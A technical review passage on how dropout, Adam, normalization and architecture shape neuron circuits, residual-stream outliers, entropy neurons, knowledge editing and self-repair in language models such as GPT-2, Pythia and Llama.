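To narrow down the explanations, the researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates. They think this favours the last two, since neurons with different rare features or independent errors would need different weights. GPT-2 Small had more similar weights than either GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M. As with universal neurons, the two GPT-2 models differ despite having the same dropout rate, so something besides dropout must affect duplication.

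### Neuron circuits in Llama

More recent work examines how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), led by the research lab Transluce, studies Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that was probably pretrained without dropout. The paper's main test is subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

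The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on the task. To test a circuit, they applied mean ablation to every unit outside it and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, measured for the circuit alone, for the model with every unit ablated, and for the full model. If these differences are 3.6, 0 and 4, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also ablated only the circuit, which should remove almost all of the model's preference for the right verb if the circuit is good.

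About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, even though a neuron counted separately at each token position. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. The circuits were about as small as those built with sparse autoencoders. Results on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

Earlier researchers viewed neurons less favourably partly because they often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the second linear map, as the "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of the activations inside the layer. They attribute the difference to the activation function, an explanation that agrees with the theory and doesn't involve dropout. The comparison is less clean than a rotation test, however, because a layer also has more neurons than output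 coordinates.

The remaining gap came from the method of estimating each neuron's importance. The standard method, integrated gradients, changes an activation in small steps and tracks the effect on the output. With it, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those from sparse autoencoders. A newer method, RelP, removed the difference. It holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed at their current values and needs only one backward pass through the network. The final tests used the original model, so this simplification doesn't explain the improvement.

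### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital.

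The descriptions came from an earlier Transluce project. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and a second model predicted the neuron's activations from each one. Transluce kept the description that gave the best predictions.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in the group for naming a capital had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and in most of them it switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

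This is stronger evidence than a matching description, because it shows what the neurons do. But the hand-picked circuit looks tidier than it is, since it omits more than nine-tenths of the important neurons. Some descriptions also fit loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the Austin neurons to words ending in "un".

Of the 23 neurons, 13 are labeled as taking part through negative activations, which are expected to matter in Llama's SwiGLU neurons.

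### The case for sparse autoencoders

Many researchers doubt that neurons are good units at all. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* argues that interpretable features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons, so tracing them neuron by neuron produces circuits too large to use. It proposes using a transcoder instead, which is a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time.

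This is compatible with the Llama results, because Arora and colleagues counted the neurons that matter to one output but did not test whether each has a single meaning. A polysemantic neuron could be essential for choosing between "is" and "are" and serve an unrelated function in other sentences. A feature might also involve thousands of neurons, of which a few account for most of its effect on a given task.

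Small circuits can still be hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues also traced the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness on the agreement task. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

Sparse autoencoders reproduce the activations imperfectly, so part of the model's behaviour ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. They can also split one feature into several, and they take extra computation to train. Neurons avoid the error term because they are the model's own units. These are good reasons to try neurons first and to include them as a baseline, as Arora and colleagues recommend. The Llama comparison doesn't show that neurons would outperform every sparse autoencoder, since it used only one published set.

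Developers who want more interpretable neurons could also train for them directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most weights constrained to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Their circuits often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that matched natural concepts. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable.

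### Extreme coordinates in the residual stream

Removing dropout should matter more in the residual stream, where no activation function makes the axes special. But in a typical layer of the model Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below −6, far outside the usual range.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, which shows how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

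kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²

In this formula, x takes the value of each coordinate of the stream at one token position, and μ is the mean of those values. If every feature had a random direction, the coordinates would follow a bell curve and the kurtosis would be about 3. A single outlier can raise it greatly. If 767 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and one more coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 90.

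A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that they aren't, because features could line up with the axes and still produce a bell curve. Comparisons between models of different widths are unreliable because a wider residual stream can reach higher values. Some studies report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores 0.

Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 on the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They changed the normalization step, but the outliers remained. They then trained models that rotated activations whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream.

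When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but appeared on the axes that the layers used for their calculations. When each layer used a different rotation, the extreme values nearly disappeared from those axes too. So the layers seem to produce these values together by repeatedly using the same coordinates. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer does not need these special axes to work.

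The paper doesn't mention dropout, but its models were probably trained without it. This is an inference from the researchers' reasoning. Residual dropout treats coordinates separately, so it would have been an obvious possible cause, but they named Adam as the strongest remaining candidate. They did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

### How Adam singles out coordinates

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (the direction and size of the change training calls for) and of the gradient's square, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 4 and 3. Plain gradient descent moves them in the direction (4, 3), while Adam scales each one separately and moves them in the direction (1, 1).

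If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves in the direction (1, 0), which is the direction (4, 3) on the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike plain gradient descent's.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model to write children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Since both runs used the same model, the difference comes from the training algorithm, whatever the dropout rate was.

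*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's speed but removes its dependence on the axes. OrthoAdam applies a random rotation to the gradient, runs Adam and rotates the result back. The researchers also changed normalization to use one learned scale for all coordinates, and attention so that a head can ignore every token. The table shows the results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters.

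| Training algorithm | Normalization scales | Attention | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | One for all coordinates | Modified | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Ordinary | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 380.9 |
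| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188.4 |

RMSProp, like Adam, scales the update for each weight separately. The first four rows are strong evidence that such algorithms contribute to the outliers. The last three show that Adam is not the only cause, since restoring either ordinary attention or a separate scale for each coordinate brought the outliers back.

Ordinary attention mostly affects outliers on the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that isn't useful for the current input often puts its weight on the first token, the only one that every later position can attend to. In longer training runs with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam cut kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first. Adam therefore seems to explain most of the outliers throughout a text, and attention much of the extreme kurtosis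 on the first token.

### Other ways to remove the outliers

Larger models also need more than one change to prevent outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, an algorithm that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling each weight's update separately. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon, partly because they still trained the embeddings with Adam. It fell to 0.04 when they also used a single normalization scale and added a linear map that spreads the embeddings over all coordinates. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) likewise lists Adam as a main source of outliers and Muon alone as an insufficient remedy.

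Other researchers reduced the outliers by changing the architecture. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), gates that can switch off attention heads cut average kurtosis in a small OPT model from 1,777 to about 42. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that in models with 7 billion parameters, a redesigned transformer block kept kurtosis below 10, while the standard block exceeded 600 with about the same loss. Adam's effect on the stream therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

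Developers may adopt such changes for practical reasons, since extreme values make quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) harder. This matters for interpretability because a model without dropout, Adam or separate normalization scales has very little left to make the coordinates of its residual stream different from other directions.

### Do the extreme coordinates mean anything?

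The outliers show that some axes are special, but they don't show that those axes represent features. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. They suspect these coordinates are a by-product of the training algorithm and do not correspond to any meaningful property of the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with the extreme coordinates, but they give no figures.

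The evidence for the remaining coordinates is also weak. De Varda and colleagues found that the stream's original axes matched across models only slightly better than rotated axes did. The large circuits that Arora and colleagues got from MLP outputs, which use the stream's axes, also suggest that single coordinates are poor units of study. In a model without dropout, researchers have much better grounds for studying single neurons than single stream coordinates.

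Restoring dropout would probably also not make the stream's coordinates easier to use. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models with 6 billion parameters at residual dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, keeping the other settings fixed. Models trained at higher rates lost more accuracy when the researchers stored the models' numbers as 8-bit integers.

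Outliers often cause such losses, because one extreme value forces all the others onto a coarser scale, so dropout may make extreme values worse. But when Ahmadian and colleagues counted outlier coordinates in models from their experiments, the counts did not clearly track the loss of accuracy. The researchers also did not test whether features lined up with the axes, so dropout's effect on the meaning of single coordinates in a language model of this size is still unknown.

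## What changes inside a model when only dropout is changed?

In one controlled comparison, dropout on the residual stream changed the matrix a language model uses to score the next token. There is weaker evidence that dropout makes a model's knowledge slightly harder to edit, and no clear evidence that it affects extreme coordinates. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of how interpretable neurons are with and without dropout.

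### Why matched pairs matter

Comparing GPT-2 with Llama reveals little about dropout, because the two also differ in size, training text, activation function, normalization and position encoding. Comparing two models that are identical apart from dropout removes these differences.

A single matched pair of models can't separate a small effect of dropout from chance, because two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce somewhat different models. Dropout also makes a model slightly worse in single-epoch training, so some differences may appear only because one model has learned less. Pona handled this in toy models by stopping the better model's training early, but researchers have rarely done the same with language models.

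Individual neurons are hard to compare directly between a model trained with dropout and one trained without it. Dropout's random noise changes the course of training, so the hundredth neuron in one model may not have the same function as the hundredth in the other. It is safer to compare totals, such as how many neurons of a certain kind each model has.

### How entropy neurons work

The most detailed matched result concerns the unembedding matrix W_U, which scores the possible next tokens. If x is the final stream vector, then

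scores = W_U LN(x)

where LN is the final normalization. The model converts the scores into probabilities, and the entropy of those probabilities is a rough measure of how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ P(t) ln P(t)

The sum runs over all tokens t. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

Entropy neurons change this entropy, with little effect on which token ranks first, by writing to directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first token's logit is 4 higher, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector that is as long as the stream, perpendicular to it, and mapped to zero by W_U. The stream becomes √2 times as long, so normalization reduces the logit difference to 4/√2, or 2.83. The first token still ranks first, but its probability falls to 94.4%,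 and the entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

Stolfo and colleagues identified six such neurons in GPT-2 Small by looking for large output weights combined with a nearly equal direct effect on all token scores. This combination is odd because weight decay penalizes large weights, so training would be unlikely to keep them unless they did something useful.

To test whether these neurons act through normalization, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalization's divisor at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is

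share = 1 − (change with the divisor held) / (total change)

If the loss normally changes by 0.05 but changes by only 0.01 when the divisor is held fixed, then 80% of the change depends on the divisor. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect.

The researchers found the ignored directions by calculating the singular values of W_U. GPT-2 Small has 768 of them, and they drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. That leaves about a dozen directions with almost no direct influence on the scores, and all six entropy neurons wrote almost entirely to those directions. This is surprising because the model has only 768 dimensions for distinguishing about 50,000 tokens.

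Entropy neurons seem to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. In one text, GPT-2 Small confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and one entropy neuron reduced the resulting spike in loss. The same neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions.

This neuron is especially important when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, and it became much more confident during the second copy. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average, entropy in the second copy fell by up to another 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the same intervention reduced entropy by up to 20%.

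Researchers often estimate a component's effect on the token scores by treating the normalization's divisor as fixed. *Transformers don't need LayerNorm at inference time* describes this as an imperfect approximation. It is especially poor for entropy neurons, because they work by changing the divisor. If dropout makes these neurons more common or stronger, the approximation will be less reliable in models trained with dropout.

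### The Pythia-160M pair

Stolfo and colleagues expected dropout to create more of these ignored directions. They reasoned that dropout encourages a model to encode information redundantly, and that this redundancy would appear as linear dependence within W_U. They therefore compared the two Pythia-160M models. Residual dropout lowered the singular values of W_U, especially the smallest ten or so.

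The gap is larger among the smallest singular values, which suggests that dropout weakened the least influential directions more than the rest. If dropout had only scaled down the whole matrix, every singular value would have fallen by the same percentage, and the largest values would show the largest gap. For example, a 20% reduction would turn 100 into 80 and 10 into 8.

This doesn't show that redundancy was the cause. In the linear networks that Mianjy and colleagues studied, dropout shrinks every direction and can eliminate the weakest ones. A similar effect could weaken the bottom directions of W_U even if the model stored nothing twice.

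The proposed link between redundancy and ignored directions also needs a correction. Stolfo and colleagues place the dependence among the rows of W_U, which has one row for each token. With about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers each, the rows are linearly dependent in any model. W_U ignores a direction only if its columns, one for each coordinate of the stream, are linearly dependent.

Dropout could also affect where the ignored directions lie. Suppose, leaving normalization aside, that each of two stream coordinates adds 1 point to a token's lead per unit of activation. A neuron that writes (5, −5) has no direct effect because the two contributions cancel. But if dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes the first coordinate and scales the second to −5.56, the lead falls by 5.56 points.

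If W_U instead maps the second coordinate to zero, a neuron can write (0, 7.07), a vector of the same length, and have no direct effect whether or not dropout removes that coordinate. Residual dropout should therefore make the directions that W_U maps to zero more likely to lie along the coordinate axes. Measuring the lengths of W_U's columns could confirm this, since a few would be close to zero.

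Showing that dropout makes entropy neurons more common would still require counting them in both models. More ignored directions make more entropy neurons possible, but don't show that more formed during training. The paper also doesn't report its dropout rate, so we can't assume the result came from the usual rate of 0.1.

Other researchers could check this inference with public models. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-alldropout* and *pythia-160m-attndropout* are versions of the same model, and their names suggest that one was trained with every kind of dropout and the other with only attention dropout. Neither comes with a description of its training, and no other study seems to have used them.

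The version with dropout only in attention would be a useful control, because attention dropout adds noise without removing individual coordinates of the residual stream. If its singular values were equally low, dropping coordinates could not be the explanation. EleutherAI has also released versions of Pythia-160M trained from other random seeds, which would show how much the smallest singular values vary by chance.

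### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in several other models and found them in nearly all, including some trained without dropout. The share of these neurons' effect that passed through normalization varied widely.

| Model | Dropout rate in pretraining | Share of the effect passing through normalization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Probably 0.1 | About 80% |
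| Phi-2 | Unclear, possibly 0.1 | About 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | Probably 0 | About 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 0 | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | Probably 0 | 30–40% |

Dropout is probably not necessary for strong entropy neurons, although it may still promote them. Llama 2 was probably trained without dropout, yet its share in the table is as high as GPT-2 Small's. The other models in the table support the idea that dropout strengthens entropy neurons.

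No other obvious difference explains the pattern either. GPT-2 Small is the smallest model in the table and Llama 2 is the largest, and both have a high share. GPT-2 and Gemma each use a single matrix for embedding and scoring tokens, but they fall into different groups. Llama 2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm, but they also fall into different groups. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training settings cause the variation, but they did not test which ones.

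The percentages also measure how the strongest entropy neurons exert their effect, whereas the researchers' inference from the Pythia pair was about how many such neurons a model has. For most of these models, the researchers defined the ignored directions as those with the lowest 1% of singular values, so each of those models had some by definition, however large the values were.

Models can also adjust their confidence by moving their predictions toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in their training text. When a model is very unsure, its predictions tend toward those frequencies, with common tokens such as "the" getting more probability than rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia 410M that make this adjustment, and they call them token frequency neurons.

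One of these neurons suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

In Pythia 1B, some token frequency neurons changed the distance between the model's predictions and the overall token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect. Perhaps dropout shifts a model from one method of adjusting confidence to the other. But the two models differ in many other ways, which could explain this just as well. Comparing the Pythia-160M versions would be a fairer test.

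### Is knowledge harder to edit after dropout?

Liu, Bauer and Manning found that models trained without dropout did better on language ability. Dropout might also affect how a model stores facts. They used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT, to compare how easily they could edit BERT models trained with and without dropout.

MEND changes the model's weights. It takes a desired correction, such as a new answer to a factual question, and computes the gradient that would make the correction more likely. Small helper networks, trained in advance, turn this gradient into a weight change meant to fix the answer without disturbing unrelated ones. ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns a small adjustment to apply to the model's hidden vectors as the model processes text.

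MEND succeeded slightly more often on models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well on both. Liu, Bauer and Manning infer that dropout leads a model to store facts in several copies, which makes the facts harder to change by editing weights.

For example, suppose the new answer has a score of 2, and one layer gives the old answer a score of 3. An edit that removes that layer's contribution lets the new answer win. But if a second layer also contributes 3, the old answer still scores 3 after the edit and remains ahead.

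BERT applies dropout to the output of each layer, which favors copies in different layers. MEND typically edits only a few layers, so copies elsewhere could survive. ReFT could avoid this problem by acting on the hidden vector after both layers have added their contributions. BERT's dropout placement and the difference between the two methods are therefore both consistent with the inference.

However, an edit can still succeed when the model stores copies of a fact. The gradient covers every layer that MEND is allowed to change, so MEND could weaken both copies at once, or raise the new answer's score above 6 without removing either copy. A simpler explanation for the result is that the models trained without dropout were better language models overall, and MEND may work better on a more accurate model, however many copies of a fact it stores.

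ReFT's equal success does not rule this out, because a method that learns its own adjustment may depend less on the quality of the original model. A small difference that appears with only one of two methods is weak evidence about where facts are stored.

A better test would let MEND edit progressively more layers. If the disadvantage comes from copies of facts in layers MEND couldn't edit, the gap between the models should shrink as it edits more of them. Researchers could also train a model without dropout, stop once it predicts text as well as the dropout model, and then edit it. If MEND did no better on that model than on the dropout model, the original gap would probably reflect general ability instead of duplicated facts.

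### Does dropout change extreme coordinates?

Residual dropout could plausibly discourage extreme coordinates in the residual stream. For example, a stream might have 768 coordinates, one with a value of 20 written by a single layer and the rest with a typical size of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the extreme value becomes 22.2 if it is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The stream's length is 35.5 with the extreme value and 27.7 without it, so after normalization the other coordinates are 28% larger when it is missing. Later layers would have to handle that jump at a tenth of token positions.

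Ahmadian and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models that differ only in residual dropout, which makes them the best available test. The table shows how each model's average score on eight benchmarks changed after the researchers stored its numbers as 8-bit integers, and how many outlier coordinates it had.

| Dropout rate | Average score before | Relative change after 8-bit storage | Outlier coordinates | Token positions affected |
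|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.93 | +0.32% | 2 | 33.0% |
| 0.1 | 64.96 | +0.31% | 2 | 44.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.17 | −0.27% | 2 | 44.9% |
| 0.8 | 51.17 | −0.57% | 1 | 19.2% |

The trend toward larger drops in score at higher dropout rates is weak. At rates of 0 and 0.1, scores rose slightly after rounding. Rounding a model's numbers is unlikely to improve it, so changes of about 0.3% may be noise. The drop at a rate of 0.4 is no larger than that, so it may be noise too.

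Most of that loss also comes from one benchmark, COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The score on its test set fell from 71.0 to 69.4. The average change across the other seven benchmarks was very close to zero. The model with a rate of 0.8 lost more, but it was so much worse to begin with that it is a poor guide to ordinary models. There was no meaningful difference between no dropout and the usual rate of 0.1.

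The outlier counts show no trend either. A common definition of an outlier requires the same coordinate to exceed 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of token positions. None of the 6-billion-parameter models had an outlier by this definition. The counts in the table use a looser rule, where a value is extreme if it is more than four standard deviations above the mean.

By that rule, the models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 each had two outliers, although these affected somewhat more token positions in the models with dropout. The normalization argument predicts the opposite, but the difference could easily be chance, since there was only one training run at each rate and only two outliers in each model.

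The counts may also come too early in training to show an effect of dropout. The researchers stopped these runs at 75,000 steps. When they trained a model of the same size to completion without dropout, keeping the other settings, it had seven outliers instead of two.

Other training choices had larger effects than dropout. A model trained with weaker weight decay and in fp16, a number format with a narrower range, had eight outliers and lost 1.73% after 8-bit storage. This suggests that the looser rule can detect large changes and that dropout did not cause one that large at this stage.

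Accuracy after quantization is a poor substitute for measuring outliers directly. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) trained the same model with several optimizers and found that kurtosis and another common outlier measure did not predict the model's accuracy after quantization. Even a convincing loss of accuracy from quantization at high dropout rates would therefore not show that dropout had produced more extreme coordinates.

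Ahmadian and colleagues also report that, within each set of comparisons, the models that lost more accuracy generally had more uneven LayerNorm scales in many layers. Uneven scales give some coordinates more weight than others. If the pattern holds for the dropout models, high dropout rates may make the stream's axes more special without increasing the number of outliers. However, the paper's detailed comparison is between number formats, not dropout rates.

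### Neuron interpretability is still untested

None of these comparisons measures how well people can understand individual neurons. The claim that dropout aligns features with single coordinates still depends mainly on toy models, such as those in *Superposition and Dropout*.

Researchers could compare neurons in the Pythia-160M versions using existing methods. Sparse probes would show whether features depend on fewer neurons in one version than in another. Researchers could also generate a short description of each neuron automatically and measure how accurately it predicts the neuron's activations. Repeating both tests on the models trained with other random seeds would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

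Those models would still not test dropout on the neurons themselves, because Pythia's "hidden dropout" acts on layer outputs. A pair of models that differed only in hidden-activation dropout, like the dropout Gao and colleagues used on repeated data, would test more directly whether dropping neurons makes each one more meaningful.

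## Does a model trained without dropout respond differently to ablation?

Models trained without dropout can compensate for a missing attention head or layer, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout may still have made GPT-2 more redundant, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing two models that differ only in dropout. In Llama and similar models, though, removing a few certain neurons, or even a single weight, can destroy the model's ability to produce text. Dropout might reduce this fragility, but the best evidence comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

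### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The suggestion that dropout causes self-repair comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured success by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's, and the difference averaged 3.56.

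Three attention heads in the later layers, called name mover heads, perform most of the final step by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed any sign of which name was correct.

The researchers expected the model to fail, but the difference in scores fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name. The researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name mover heads, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored the repeated name, "John".

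Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout had made the model robust to failing parts, and said that finding the cause would take more work. The idea is plausible, but GPT-2's dropout doesn't closely resemble their experiment. OpenAI probably used attention dropout at a rate of 0.1, which would have cut each name mover head off from the right name about a tenth of the time, and all three at once only about one time in a thousand. Residual dropout acts on the combined output of all the heads, so it never removes one head and leaves the others intact.

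Another possible explanation is that the task is narrow. Wang and colleagues note that components are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a small part of what a model does. Two heads could both copy names in these sentences but do different things in other text.

### Self-repair without dropout

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behavior in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time at the final token, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

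They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond. Suppose a layer's direct effect is 2. If later layers don't respond, ablating the layer lowers the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.6, later layers have restored 1.4, or 70% of the drop.

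McGrath and colleagues found that for most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. Later layers compensated most for ablations at middle depths, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when one is cut off.

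They also report that compensation explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. Prompts with a larger direct effect at that layer also had a larger compensating change, and the relationship was nearly linear. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored.

Some of the compensation came, in some cases, from a later attention layer. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The rest came from the late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the top answer but reduce it less when an earlier layer stops promoting it. If an earlier layer adds 2 to the score and a late MLP layer therefore subtracts 1.4, ablating the earlier layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6.

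This second process, a reduction in what the researchers call erasure, doesn't require a backup component to start supplying the answer. At layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure, so the 92% figure is poor evidence for the kind of redundancy that dropout was supposed to create. The attention layers that compensated are closer to GPT-2's backup heads, and they mattered more after ablations of earlier layers.

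### Does this disprove the dropout explanation?

McGrath and colleagues' result disproves the general claim that a model needs dropout to repair itself. They write that it disproves the hypothesis that dropout was responsible for self-repair, but Wang and colleagues were trying to explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Self-repair could have more than one cause, and dropout might have made those heads stronger or more numerous.

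The result still weakens the case that dropout causes self-repair. If a model can develop self-repair without dropout, GPT-2 might have developed its backup heads without it too, so those heads are no longer a reason to suspect that dropout had an effect.

The two experiments can't show how much dropout contributed to recovery after ablation, because they differ in too many other ways. GPT-2 Small is far smaller than the Chinchilla model. The GPT-2 experiment ablated three heads on a task about names, while the Chinchilla experiment ablated whole layers on factual questions. Their main results also measure different things, since GPT-2 lost 5% of its total lead for the right name, while Chinchilla failed to recover about 30% of one layer's contribution.

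A fairer test would apply the same ablations to two models that differ only in dropout. EleutherAI's versions of Pythia-160M could serve as the pair if someone confirms how they were trained. If dropout matters, later heads should make up for more of the ablation's effect in the version trained with it. Researchers would need to count heads that take over the ablated component's work separately from those that merely erase less of its output, since dropout might affect the two differently.

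McGrath and colleagues were also puzzled that a model would develop self-repair. Nobody ablates a model in normal use, so protection against ablation seems to waste parameters. They suggest that training may sometimes damage parts of a network by accident, and that this "natural dropout" favors networks that can compensate for it. They stress that this is conjecture. To support it, researchers would have to show that such damage happens often enough during training to matter.

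### Other explanations for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, offer explanations of self-repair that don't depend on damage during training. They ablated single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect.

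Self-repair appeared in the later layers of all these model families, including Pythia, which was trained without dropout. But it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better with the head ablated. The experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of dropout, so they don't show whether GPT-2 repairs itself more than it would have if trained without dropout.

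Part of the repair comes from the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, the score of the correct token changes by

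change = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

Pythia models run each attention layer in parallel with an MLP layer, so only normalization comes after the heads in the last layer, which makes its effect easier to isolate. The models still compensate when some of these heads are ablated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

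How often the divisor falls also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation reduced the divisor on 91% of the selected tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a side effect of the experiment. Researchers can reduce it by avoiding zero ablation or by holding the divisor at its original value.

Rushing and Nanda also traced reduced erasure to individual neurons. In more than 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of the ablated head. The neurons responsible changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

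Their more speculative explanation is that each layer improves on a draft of the answer, so a later head does a task only if no earlier head has already done it. GPT-2's backup heads fit this explanation, because they also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. They also start copying names when researchers give them the version of the residual stream that the regular name mover heads read.

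On this account, a backup head is an ordinary head that happens to come later, and dropout isn't needed to produce it. But the account doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated patterns aren't repaired.

### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does report a difference between GPT-2 and most newer models. The researchers recorded what each layer (an attention layer plus the MLP layer after it) adds to the residual stream. They compared the directions of these additions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

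In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The average similarity between neighboring layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

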